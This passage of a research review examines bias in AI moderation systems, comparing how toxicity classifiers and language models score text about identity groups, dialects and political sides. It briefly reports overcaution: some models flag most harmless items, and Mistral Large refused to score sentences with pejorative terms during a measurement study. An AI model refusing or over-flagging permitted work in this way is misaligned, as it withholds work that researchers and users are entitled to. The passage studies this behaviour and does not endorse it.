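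Hartmann and colleagues tested whether group names were responsible by swapping them, using 34 pairs of words such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian". This gave 25,738 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts from HateXplain. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and both kinds of text. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, but the label "LGBTQ+" by only 0.05. Amazon's service reacted strongly to "Muslim" and "Jewish". OpenAI's endpoint was the least uneven overall.

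The effects for women and black people were fairly small, and terms for Latin Americans usually scored lower than "white". Averaged over the five services, "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, "Being Black is fun" 0.31 and "Being Latinx is fun" 0.24. We would expect this if the services learned from how often each word appears in hateful text, and it doesn't fit a general rule that minorities score higher. Hate speech data can be lopsided. In HateXplain, 85% of the posts that contained one of the minority terms used in the test were hateful, as were 97% of the posts that contained terms relating to Muslims.

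The same reliance on particular words helps explain why hateful texts are missed. Hartmann and colleagues masked words in the misclassified texts to see which ones had influenced the score. Words like "gay", "jews" and "muslim" often caused harmless texts to be flagged, while words like "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts pass. If a service relies on group names and insults, a writer can avoid detection by using neither. In a sample of the missed hateful texts, between 8% and 15% referred to the group by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar name.

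The researchers also read about 900 of the wrongly flagged texts and sorted them by the apparent reason for the mistake. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's mistakes and 15% of OpenAI's, but only 6% of Perspective's, which suggests that Jigsaw's efforts to correct this fault had some effect. Counter-speech, in which the writer criticises or quotes someone else's hate, accounted for 6% to 9% in every service, and dialect for 1% to 7%. These are shares of each service's mistakes, so they don't show how often a service flags a particular kind of text.

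Reclaimed slurs are a harder case because both causes apply. Slurs appear in many real attacks, and the same word may be friendly or hostile depending on who uses it. Hartmann and colleagues attributed 10% of OpenAI's mistakes and 6% of Amazon's to reclaimed language, but none of Google's or Perspective's. Slurs used without hate, a neighbouring category, accounted for 23% of Perspective's mistakes, the largest share for any service. Whether a slur counts as reclaimed depends on the writer's identity, which is hard to judge from a short post, so the division between the two categories is uncertain.

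Google's results need particular caution because the error rates may partly reflect how the researchers set up the service. It flagged up to 99% of the harmless ToxiGen texts about some groups, with the worst results for Jewish people and people with disabilities, yet swapping "Christian" for "Muslim" hardly changed its scores. The audit took the highest score among the categories it considered relevant, and its list of Google's categories includes "Religion & belief" and "Health". If those two counted towards hate, the service would have flagged text about Jewish people or disability for its topic alone, and the two religious terms would have scored about the same.

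The audit also predates the September 2024 version of OpenAI's moderation model, so its figures for OpenAI describe an older system.

### Language models used as moderators

Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark, which tests general-purpose language models as moderators, includes 200 items from ToxiGen, half of them harmless statements about groups. One of these reads "coming out to my parents was the hardest thing i ever had to do" and goes on to call the experience freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, while Gemma-2-9B did not.

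| Model | Harmless ToxiGen items flagged | Harmful ToxiGen items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% |

The rates vary widely, but a high rate here does not prove that a model reacts to identity terms. Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, including 86% of the harmless items in a set of ordinary dialogues and every harmless item in a set about everyday morality. Its answers also depended on the form of the question. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the model's false positive rate on a different set fell from 97% to 33%.

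Mistral-7B is more plausibly sensitive to group names, since it flagged 61% of the harmless ToxiGen items but only 27% of the harmless dialogues. But it also flagged 65% of the harmless items in another set that was not specifically about groups. Hu gives no results by group or dialect and did not swap group names, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether a model is reacting to a word like "gay" or flags text readily in general.

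Across six of the seven sets, the four guard models that Hu tested flagged between 4% and 19% of harmless items, while the general-purpose models flagged an average of 33%. ShieldGemma flagged the smallest share of harmless items but missed half of the harmful ones.

### Could the difference be in the text?

A defender of these classifiers could argue that some groups of texts contain more swearing or hostility than others. If tweets in African American English contain more profanity, and the developer defined profanity as toxic, then the classifier flags them more often, as the developer intended.

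It is fairly clear that identity terms themselves affect the scores, because the strongest tests hold everything else constant. Profanity can't explain why "Being gay is great" scores higher than "Being straight is great". Swapping terms can distort the meaning of real posts, but classifiers also reacted to LGBTQIA+ terms in the simple templates. For German, translation similarly keeps the content close to constant while the language changes, and the test that began with Italian tweets makes it unlikely that the translation software had merely removed the insults.

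The evidence on dialect is less well controlled. When Sap and colleagues compared average scores in their two large collections, they assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect. They acknowledge this in a footnote and add that checking it would take a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. Some of the gap between the averages of 38.7% and 18.5% could therefore come from a real difference in swearing.

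Base rates still affect the false positive rates of 46.3% and 9.0%, even though those rates cover only tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. The classifier was right about 94.3% of the African American English tweets in that test, which is possible only if annotators had labelled at least 88% of them offensive. The 46.3% was therefore calculated from the remaining eighth or less. A classifier that learns from such data can score well by calling almost every tweet in the dialect offensive.

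Much of that imbalance may come from how the compilers found the tweets. They searched for terms from a hate speech database, so they would have collected many African American English tweets with a slur or swear word and few without one. Even if every label were correct, the dialect would then be over-represented among offensive tweets, as "gay" was in the Wikipedia comments.

Subject matter may add to the gap. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the tweets in the Founta set by topic and found that some topics were both strongly associated with African American English and unusually likely to be labelled abusive. Annotators may have disliked how certain subjects were discussed, or those discussions may in fact have been more abusive.

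The experiment that told annotators the likely dialect avoids these problems because everyone rated the same tweets. It shows that at least part of the gap in the labels arises because annotators know little about the speaker. Researchers would need to do for African American English what Nogara and colleagues did for German to measure how much of the gap in the scores comes from dialect alone. They would write many messages with the same meaning in both varieties, have speakers of both confirm that they are equally inoffensive, and compare the scores.

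## Are insults about some groups flagged more readily than the same insults about others?

Classifiers also score open insults unevenly. The same hostile sentence can get a high score if it is about Muslims and a low one if it is about rich people. Much of this matches the lists of protected characteristics in companies' hate policies, which cover traits such as race and religion but usually leave out wealth and politics. Those lists can't explain the gap between Democrats and Republicans that one researcher found in OpenAI's moderation endpoint in early 2023. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of that comparison on the current version.

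### Rozado's test of OpenAI's endpoint

In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 templates to make the same 6,764 sentences for each of 78 group labels. In January 2023 he ran them through the endpoint and compared the groups' average scores in its "hate" category. Results were similar with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the work.

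Insults about women scored higher than the same insults about men. The political labels also differed. In this table, first place is the highest average score of the 78:

| Left-leaning label | Place | Right-leaning label | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 47 | Right-wingers | 69 |
| Left-wing people | 49 | Right-wing people | 59 |
| Liberals | 58 | Conservatives | 66 |
| Leftists | 61 | Rightists | 70 |
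| Democrat voters | 67 | Republican voters | 76 |
| Democrats | 72 | Republicans | 77 |

The left-leaning label ranked higher in all six pairs, which is hard to attribute to chance or to one unusual word. But the wording also mattered, since "right-wing people" ranked above "leftists" and "conservatives" above "Democrats". Every political label was in the lower half of the ranking, and only "wealthy people" ranked below "Republicans".

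With this many sentences, even a trivial gap would be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more. Rozado measured it with eta squared:

Eta squared = variation between the group averages / total variation in scores

The measure is 0 if every group has the same average and 1 if the group's name alone determines the score. It was 0.078 for women and men, 0.066 for the eight ideological labels and 0.024 for the four party labels. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. In all three comparisons, the choice of adjective and template accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

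The 0.078 for women and men means that the averages were about 0.58 standard deviations apart. The gap between the parties was at most about 0.31 standard deviations, because part of the 0.024 comes from differences between labels for the same party, such as "Democrats" and "Democrat voters".

Eta squared can be small even when a gap is very consistent. Suppose every insult scored exactly 0.1 higher when aimed at Democrats than at Republicans, and scores within each group varied across adjectives with a standard deviation of 0.3. Eta squared would be only 0.027, even though the version about Democrats scored higher every time. Counting how often that happened would show how consistent the gap is, but Rozado's brief gives only averages and overall effect sizes.

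The brief also doesn't give the share of each group's sentences that scored high enough to be flagged. Insults about both parties ranked low, so it's plausible that most scored below the threshold, in which case the gap would have changed few flagging decisions.

Rozado says that the ranking often, but not always, matches left-leaning views about which groups are vulnerable. Disabled, black and gay people were at the top. He names elderly, poor and less educated people as exceptions. "Elderly people" came 41st, "uneducated people" 53rd, "poor people" 56th and "high school dropouts" 63rd, all below "whites" (25th) and "Christians" (37th). Other ranks are just as hard to explain by left-leaning views. "Non-disabled" came 23rd, ahead of "Native Americans" at 26th, and two names for the same group ranked far apart, with "blacks" 2nd and "African Americans" 19th.

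All this describes only one category of a system that OpenAI has since replaced. The harassment category, which now covers insults about political groups, was not yet available to developers when Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described the endpoint for OpenAI in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*.

### The same sentences in seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) come closest to repeating the earlier test on the newer endpoint. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, they gave identical sentences to the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, to Perspective, and to four general-purpose language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

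Each sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 group names and a hostile phrase such as "are criminals" or "don't work hard enough". Most sentences then added a call to act, ranging from "and we can't let them continue unchecked" to "and they need to be exterminated". Every group appeared with every combination, which made 7,668 sentences per group and 958,500 in all. (The paper reports 55 hostile phrases, but these totals imply 54.) The researchers also wrote positive and neutral sentences about the same groups.

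The language models received a short instruction to rate each text for hate speech from 1 to 10 and to say whether it needed flagging. The instruction didn't define hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes had tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences and found that each model's answers hardly depended on the prompt's wording.

The systems disagreed with one another much more. Average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. Some of this disagreement is only a matter of units, because OpenAI's number expresses the model's confidence that a text breaks a policy, while the language models were rating how hateful it was. It is safer to compare groups within one system. The paper quotes scores for both "Christians" and "woke people" from six of the seven:

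| System | Christians | Woke people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral endpoint | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

All six classifiers scored insults about Christians higher, and the difference was by far the largest on OpenAI's endpoint. A policy that covers religion but not ideology would produce that result, but a system that simply protected the left probably would not.

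Across all seven systems, the average was highest for labels for sexual orientation (0.822), race (0.786) and gender (0.769). It was lowest for interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.500), for education and ideology (both 0.557) and for class (0.576). These averages probably exaggerate the effect of the characteristic itself, because some labels are slurs, which can raise the score on their own. Five of the eight labels for sexual orientation appear to be slurs. The labels also include Nazis and members of the Ku Klux Klan, and a system that gives "All Nazis are evil" a low score isn't failing to protect anyone.

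The 125 labels include Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives, but the paper doesn't discuss how their scores compare, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Rozado's finding about the parties. The audit by Hartmann and colleagues, which found OpenAI's endpoint the least uneven of five services, doesn't test that finding either, because it compared marginalised groups with dominant ones.

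A comparison between systems also can't show which one is right. Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' results with people's perceptions of hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. Fasching thinks it "highly likely" that Facebook, Instagram and X use or are considering systems like these, though the platforms don't disclose which systems they use.

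### Shifting decision boundaries

Fasching and Lelkes also asked whether a given score leads to the same verdict for every group. For each system that gave yes-or-no verdicts, which Perspective does not, they fitted a logistic curve to the results for each group:

Probability of a flag = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

The decision boundary, −a / b, is the score at which this probability reaches one half. A system that applies one standard to everyone should have the same boundary for every group.

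The two moderation endpoints each used the same boundary for every group, flagging text from a score of about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.629 for Mistral. In the four language models, the boundary varied by group. Mistral Large tended to flag text about Christians or woke people from a score of about 0.4 and text about Asians from about 0.5, but text with slurs for black people only above 0.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mostly had lower boundaries, which were effectively zero for some slurs.

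These shifts are hard to interpret. A language model writes its score and verdict in the same short answer, so it may not be applying a threshold to the score. If it flags almost every sentence containing a particular slur, there are too few unflagged sentences to locate the boundary, and a value near zero could be an artefact of the curve. Mistral Large also often refused to score sentences with pejorative terms, so its results for slurs come only from the sentences it scored.

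Fasching and Lelkes recommend consistent boundaries across groups, but they point out that a fixed boundary may only move the bias to an earlier step, when the system assigns the score. OpenAI's endpoint, for example, applied the same boundary of 0.40 to insults about Christians and about woke people. The insults about Christians scored about twice that on average, while those about woke people averaged almost exactly 0.40, so far more of the insults about woke people probably went unflagged.

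### What a list of protected characteristics explains

Anti-discrimination laws such as the UK's Equality Act usually protect broad characteristics, such as race or religion, for which people have suffered discrimination. Hate policies take a similar approach. OpenAI's current definition of hate covers eight such characteristics, including race, gender and nationality, but not politics. The page for OpenAI's 2022 evaluation dataset, *openai moderation api evaluation*, shows that the definition was much the same before Rozado's test.

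The list explains much of his ranking. Of the 40 highest-scoring labels, 38 refer to a characteristic on the list, and the other two are "fat people" and "thin people". The 18 lowest-scoring labels all refer to politics, class, wealth, education or age, none of which is on the list. This also explains why poor, elderly and less educated people ranked so low.

But a list of characteristics can't explain gaps between groups within the same characteristic. For gender, "women" ranked 21st and "men" 51st. For race, "blacks" ranked 2nd and "whites" 25th. For nationality, "Mexicans" ranked 20th and "Americans" 50th.

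A likely cause of this uneven flagging is the same imbalance in training data that makes classifiers over-flag harmless mentions of some groups. Markov and colleagues found that their model could classify the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful on its own. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful.

OpenAI's attempt to correct such faults may have created new gaps. The developers added 69,000 artificial examples, some made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They labelled the sentence hateful if the subject was a demographic group, such as Latinos, and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. They wanted to teach the model that neither a group's name nor a negative word is hateful unless the two appear together.

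These templates closely resemble Rozado's, so a group that OpenAI used as a subject would probably score high in his test, while a group it left out might not. The gaps he found could therefore partly reflect which groups OpenAI happened to include.

Similar gaps appear when chat models refuse requests. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 requests for demeaning text and varied the target of each across 41 groups. They sent the requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, testing Gemini with its safety filters on and off. Mexicans were always one of the three nationalities with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the fewest.

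Among religions, all the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Taoists are a minority in most countries, so a general preference for minorities doesn't explain the low refusal rate for them. A better explanation seems to be how often people attack each group in the models' training text. The gap between women and men did not clearly reappear, since the models complied most often when the target was women or men. However, refusals are a different measure from classifier scores, and these requests did not mention political parties.

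### Why might Democrats and Republicans get different scores?

Neither party is on OpenAI's list, so the gap between them must have another source. The annotators may have leaned left and judged insults about their own side more harshly. The question *Whose judgement do the classifiers learn?* needs evidence about annotators, but an experiment with language models shows that a political outlook can have this effect. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) assigned left-wing or right-wing personas to models and asked them to detect hate speech about political groups. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B were more sensitive to hate against the side that matched their persona.

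In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, left-wing personas flagged more hate speech whichever side it was about. A political persona can therefore change how strict a model is overall, as well as which groups it protects. The experiment can't show what OpenAI's annotators believed or how their labels affected the endpoint, because a persona is only an instruction to a model that has already been trained.

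The gap could also arise without any partisan annotators. If the racist and homophobic posts in the training data often attacked liberals too, the classifier could learn to treat the word "liberals" as a sign of hate, just as "gay" became a sign of toxicity in the Wikipedia comments. OpenAI also built its classifier from a GPT model that had already learned from a large body of text, so the association could have existed before annotators labelled anything.

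Testing harmless sentences would help distinguish these explanations. If "Democrats are kind" scored higher than "Republicans are kind", the party's name alone would be raising the score. If only the insults scored differently, the annotators' judgements would be a more likely cause.

A group's name alone seems to have little effect on scores from the newer endpoint. Fasching and Lelkes found that it gave even praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan an average score of only 0.03, while Mistral's endpoint scored it above 0.99. But praise may lower a score enough to hide a small effect of the name, and the result is not evidence about the model that Rozado tested.

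### Should the same insult meet the same rule?

Rozado argues for treating all groups equally. He calls it a "slippery slope" to treat groups differently according to traits such as sex or ethnicity, or even partly chosen ones such as political affiliation, and says it usually conflicts with the values of liberal democracies. On this view, a moderator should be able to tell whether a sentence breaks the rule without knowing which group it names. Users could then predict what the rule forbids, and companies would not have to decide which groups deserve more protection.

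Hartmann and colleagues support the opposite view by defining hate speech as an act of discrimination that helps to deny its targets equal opportunities and rights. Whether an insult has that effect depends on the target's position in society, so the same sentence can do much more harm to one group than to another. They warn that failing to detect hate against LGBTQIA+ people, for example, can worsen discrimination and violence and drive people off a platform. If they are right, applying identical rules to every group would leave those at greatest risk with too little protection.

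Supporters of equal treatment can reply that people disagree politically about who is vulnerable. Rozado cites a Pew Research Center survey in which Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to see discrimination against black people. A company that adjusts its rules to vulnerability therefore has to take a position on a question that divides the parties. Vulnerability also varies by country. Christians are a majority in some and a persecuted minority in others, and a classifier given only one sentence has no information about where its readers live.

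Supporters of unequal protection can answer that ignoring some groups' greater vulnerability is also a political choice, because it leaves existing disadvantages in place. They can add that the same words are not always the same insult, since calling Jews greedy repeats an old slander and calling Scandinavians greedy does not.

Comparing the gaps between groups for different adjectives could test whether the endpoint was responding to stereotypes or to the group's name. If it was responding to stereotypes, the gaps should be largest for adjectives that have a history of use against one of the groups. If it was responding to the name, the gap should be about as large for "boring" as for "greedy". Rozado put his test online, so other researchers could try this comparison.

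A list of protected characteristics is a compromise between the two positions. It protects men and women equally, as Rozado would want, but choosing the characteristics requires a judgement about who has suffered discrimination. That judgement can be challenged, since poor and elderly people are vulnerable in many societies and OpenAI's definition of hate does not cover class or age.

The dispute matters less for political groups, because neither argument justifies the gap that Rozado found. Equal treatment rules it out, and the argument for protecting disadvantaged groups doesn't apply because, as he notes, people don't generally regard liberals or Democrats as systematically disadvantaged. A developer who found the same gap in a current system would need some other reason to keep it.

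## Are political viewpoints themselves flagged unevenly?

A classifier could flag insults about Democrats and Republicans equally often and still flag one side's arguments more than the other's. Researchers have mostly looked for this by comparing classifier scores on real text from left-wing and right-wing speakers. Some find more flags on the right, and others find slightly more on the left. These comparisons can't show that the speakers' positions caused the difference, because the speakers also differed in rudeness and topic.

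### Insults, positions and tone

Consider three posts from an argument about immigration:

- "Republicans are scum."
- "The country should admit fewer immigrants."
- "Only a moron would want to admit more immigrants."

The insult about Republicans, the kind of sentence Rozado tested, takes no position on immigration. The other two posts take the same position on immigration as each other, one civilly and one rudely. A classifier that flags only the rude one is reacting to tone, as its developer intended.

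To test whether classifiers flag political viewpoints unevenly, a study has to compare each post with one that takes the opposite position in the same tone. None of the studies below does this for any issue. Other researchers have run political statements through guard models to see what a training filter would remove.

### Two television hosts and a news programme

Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested Perspective on transcripts of three political television programmes, collected for 17 days in February 2019. *Hannity* on Fox News represented the right and *The Rachel Maddow Show* on MSNBC the left. They placed *PBS NewsHour* slightly left of centre.

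A research assistant marked the speaker turns that seemed notably civil or uncivil. Other assistants then rated 219 passages of about 200 words, some built around those turns and some chosen at random. Two people rated each passage on four ten-point scales, including polite to rude and calm to agitated.

| | Hannity | Maddow | PBS NewsHour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' average for a passage (10 = least civil) | 7.09 | 4.97 | 3.87 |
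| Perspective's average for a passage (1 = most toxic) | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Turns per episode that the assistant marked uncivil | 4.53 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| Turns per episode that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more | 6.18 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

Human raters and Perspective agreed that *Hannity* was the least civil, but Perspective wrongly rated Maddow's show as more civil than PBS because it failed to detect her sarcasm. In one passage, she mocked President Trump's idea of fireworks on the Fourth of July by predicting that he would next claim to have invented rap music. The raters gave it 7.63 out of 10 for incivility, and Perspective gave it 0.10. Hannity used open insults, and Perspective gave 0.80 to a passage containing "you psychos".

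A website that relied on Perspective would therefore catch more of Hannity's incivility than of Maddow's. That would favour whichever side prefers sarcasm to name-calling, but the fault is in how Perspective judges tone, and a sarcastic conservative would probably score as low as Maddow. The study covers only one host from each side, so it can't show which style is more common among conservatives or liberals.

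The averages also describe selected passages, not the shows as a whole. The researchers had chosen 81 of the 116 *Hannity* passages for their incivility, compared with 13 of the 44 from Maddow's show. All the raters were undergraduates at one university, and their politics may have affected how rude they found each host. Hartmann and colleagues cite a later finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If that limit already applied, Perspective left more than half of a typical passage unscored.

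The raters' scores and Perspective's had a correlation of 0.51 across the passages, so one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. VentureBeat's *AI displays bias and inflexibility in civility detection, study finds* (2021) misreported this as the two agreeing 51% of the time.

To find out which words raised the scores, the researchers put 2,671 words from the transcripts into five neutral sentences, such as "We wrote WORD on the page." Words like "Muslim", "feminism", "kill" and "rape" raised the score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or higher. Another 325 inoffensive words had a weaker effect, including "Democrats" and "Republicans", "Obama" and "Trump", and subjects such as "abortion", "gun" and "police".

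The list includes both parties' names, so it shows no obvious partisan pattern, although the paper doesn't report which name scored higher. The weaker trigger words appeared in 1,708 segments of *PBS NewsHour* and 1,537 of *Hannity*, but in only 723 of Maddow's show. This helps explain why PBS's reporting on shootings and sexual abuse scored higher than a host's mockery of the president.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

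In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) scored tweets by prominent American drag queens for toxicity and found that many of the drag queens' accounts scored higher than those of white nationalists. Critics on the left, rather than the right, would object to this gap.

They attribute this to "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults that some LGBTQ people exchange, partly to cope with hostility. Perspective can mistake these jokes for abuse. A white nationalist who argues politely for racial separation uses much less language that Perspective would score as toxic.

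The result is weak evidence about how classifiers treat political viewpoints, because a drag queen teasing a friend isn't taking a political position. The two groups also write about different subjects and use different words, so we can't attribute the gap in their scores to their beliefs.

### Election posts on X

The largest gaps between left and right come from a study of the 2024 American presidential election. In *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran 726,566 original X posts from the five weeks around election day through OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Language models labelled each post by issue and as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

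The endpoint flagged 21.4% of right-leaning posts, 18.9% of left-leaning posts and 4.0% of neutral ones. The gap between left and right varied widely by issue:

| Issue | Left-leaning posts flagged | Right-leaning posts flagged | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 18.5% | 36.8% | 18.3 |
| Violent crime | 47.8% | 65.8% | 18.0 |
| Abortion | 17.5% | 34.0% | 16.5 |
| Racial and gender inequality | 38.9% | 47.4% | 8.5 |
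| Climate change | 4.9% | 12.1% | 7.2 |
| Democracy | 12.8% | 15.3% | 2.5 |
| Healthcare and welfare | 11.7% | 13.7% | 2.0 |
| Foreign policy | 27.4% | 28.7% | 1.3 |
| Economy | 9.4% | 8.8% | −0.6 |

A gap like the one on immigration has at least three possible causes. Right-leaning users may have written more abusive posts. They may have written about different things, such as murders by immigrants, while left-leaning users wrote about visas. Or the endpoint may have treated opposition to immigration as a sign of hate.

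The near-equal rates on the economy suggest that the endpoint has no general bias against right-leaning text, since such a bias should have raised the scores there too. But they don't rule out a fault that affects only some issues. The endpoint has a category for violence, and Cao and colleagues warn that it may not reliably distinguish a description of a violent event from hostility towards someone. This could explain why it flagged more than half of all posts about violent crime.

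On abortion, subject and viewpoint can be hard to separate. People who believe that abortion kills a child can hardly explain their position without saying so, while supporters of abortion rights can make their case in terms of choice or privacy. A classifier that reacts to words for killing would then flag one side's civil arguments more often. For the people whose posts it flagged, this would be uneven treatment by viewpoint, even if neither the classifier's developer nor its annotators had any view on abortion.

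We can't tell from the study how much of the gap arises this way. Cao and colleagues checked the labels for issue and ideology against human judgement but relied on the endpoint's labels for harm. X may also have already removed some of the worst posts, so the remaining ones may not accurately reflect how abusive each side was.

Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F\*\*\* You Biden*, studied what appears to be the same collection of posts, but over a longer period and with Perspective. Republican-leaning posts had a median score of 0.144 and Democratic-leaning ones 0.129. The researchers measured the size of the difference with Cliff's delta:

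Cliff's delta = P(Republican post scores higher) − P(Democratic post scores higher)

The result was 0.014, which means that, ignoring ties, the Republican post would score higher in about 50.7% of randomly chosen pairs, barely more than chance.

Scores depended much more on whom people were replying to. Replies to Republican posts scored higher when they came from Democrats than from Republicans (Cliff's delta 0.193), and replies to Democratic posts scored higher when they came from Republicans than from Democrats (0.162). Part of this may come from how the writers' parties were labelled. The researchers told the language model to treat anger at one party as a clue that the writer supported the other, so it was more likely to recognise hostile opponents than polite ones.

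From the counts that Singh and colleagues give, about 65% of the Republicans' replies went to Democratic posts, while about 44% of the Democrats' replies went to Republican ones. Because of this difference, Republicans would have a larger share of their replies flagged even if both parties were equally rude to opponents and equally polite to allies.

### Comments on YouTube

*Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube* (Wu and Resnick, 2021) allows a comparison of liberals and conservatives in the same setting. The researchers collected 134 million comments on American political videos from January to August 2020 and used a model to predict each user's politics from their comments. They then sampled 100,000 comments for each combination of user politics and setting, and counted those that Perspective scored above 0.7.

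| Setting | Liberals' comments flagged | Conservatives' comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on own side's video | 15.73% | 14.44% |
| Comment on other side's video | 16.31% | 15.77% |
| Reply to an ally on own side's video | 12.12% | 10.18% |
| Reply to an ally on other side's video | 13.42% | 11.11% |
| Reply to an opponent on own side's video | 18.24% | 17.15% |
| Reply to an opponent on other side's video | 15.31% | 15.24% |

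The liberal rate is higher in every row, though in the last row the difference is within the margin of error. The differences are small, at most 2.3 percentage points. Answering an opponent instead of an ally made a larger difference, raising the rate by about 6 points for liberals and 7 for conservatives on their own side's videos.

Perspective gave slightly higher scores to conservatives on X in 2024 and to liberals on YouTube in 2020. One possible reason is that people are angrier when the other party holds the presidency, which Republicans held in 2020 and Democrats held in 2024. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) scored 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found that incivility had risen by 23% over a decade. The rise was largest among liberal Democrats and came partly from their reactions to Trump, according to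 *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time*, a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar pattern for anger, which is not the same as toxicity.

If the presidency has this effect, audits of the same classifier could find that it flags either party more, depending on the year. But X and YouTube also have different users, and the two studies measured the gap differently, so comparing them doesn't test this explanation.

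### How well does Perspective recognise political incivility?

All of this assumes that a high score means a text is uncivil. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) tested this by comparing Perspective's scores with human judgements of tweets by members of Congress. Hartmann and colleagues report that the F1 score did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold tested.

F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier catches:

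F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. A score of 0.33 could mean, for example, that Perspective caught half of the uncivil tweets and that three-quarters of its flags were wrong.

How bad an F1 of 0.33 is depends on how many tweets were uncivil. Flagging every tweet gives perfect recall and a precision equal to the share of tweets that are uncivil. If that share was 20%, flagging everything would also score 0.33, and Perspective would have been no help. If it was 5%, flagging everything would score only 0.10, so Perspective would have been much better than nothing but still unreliable.

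Errors on this scale can hide a real difference between the parties or create a false one. The share of a party's tweets that a classifier flags is:

Share flagged = false positive rate + share uncivil × (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a tenth of all tweets are uncivil, and the classifier catches half of these and wrongly flags one in six of the rest. Its F1 is 0.33. If it has the same error rates for both parties, a real difference of 6 percentage points in incivility appears as a difference of only 2 points in the share of tweets flagged.

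Now suppose both parties are equally uncivil, but the classifier wrongly flags 20% of the first party's civil tweets and 14% of the second's. Their flag rates then differ by 5.4 points, a larger gap than the real difference in incivility produced. Someone who saw only the flags might conclude that the first party was much ruder.

The same problem affects claims that a classifier is fair. If one party is ruder and the classifier over-flags the other, the two effects can cancel out and produce equal flag rates. A larger sample doesn't help, because the classifier makes the same kinds of errors on new tweets. Singh and colleagues could rule out chance as the reason for the tiny party gap in the posts they studied, but not a small bias in Perspective. Bias could also explain the finding about liberal Democrats in Congress, since Perspective did so badly on that kind of tweet.

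### A test that would separate the causes

To test for a reaction to viewpoint alone, researchers could write matched statements on both sides of many questions, each in a civil and a rude version:

| | Civil | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| For more immigration | "The country should admit more immigrants." | "Only a moron would want to admit fewer immigrants." |
| For less immigration | "The country should admit fewer immigrants." | "Only a moron would want to admit more immigrants." |

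If the classifier flagged one side's civil statements more often, it would be reacting to the position or to the words that express it. A gap only between the rude statements would mean that it flags rudeness more readily on one side. Because classifiers should rarely flag civil text, the researchers would need roughly 1,100 independent statements on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 2% and 4%.

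Equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing raters should judge how civil each statement is, without seeing the classifier's score. The main comparison would use only pairs that both groups consider equally civil. Otherwise the researchers' politics could determine which pairs count as fair matches.

Matched statements miss the differences in wording between opponents in real arguments. One side may write "illegal aliens" and the other "undocumented immigrants", and "aliens" is among the words that raised Perspective's scores in the television study. The researchers would also need a sample of real posts on each issue, including posts that the classifier had not flagged. Raters from both sides would label them for civility, again without seeing the scores.

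If the raters found more incivility in one side's posts, that incivility would explain some of the gap in flags. If the classifier also wrongly flagged more of that side's civil posts, those errors would explain some of the rest. The researchers could check whether the topic was responsible by comparing posts about the same event, such as a particular court ruling or murder.

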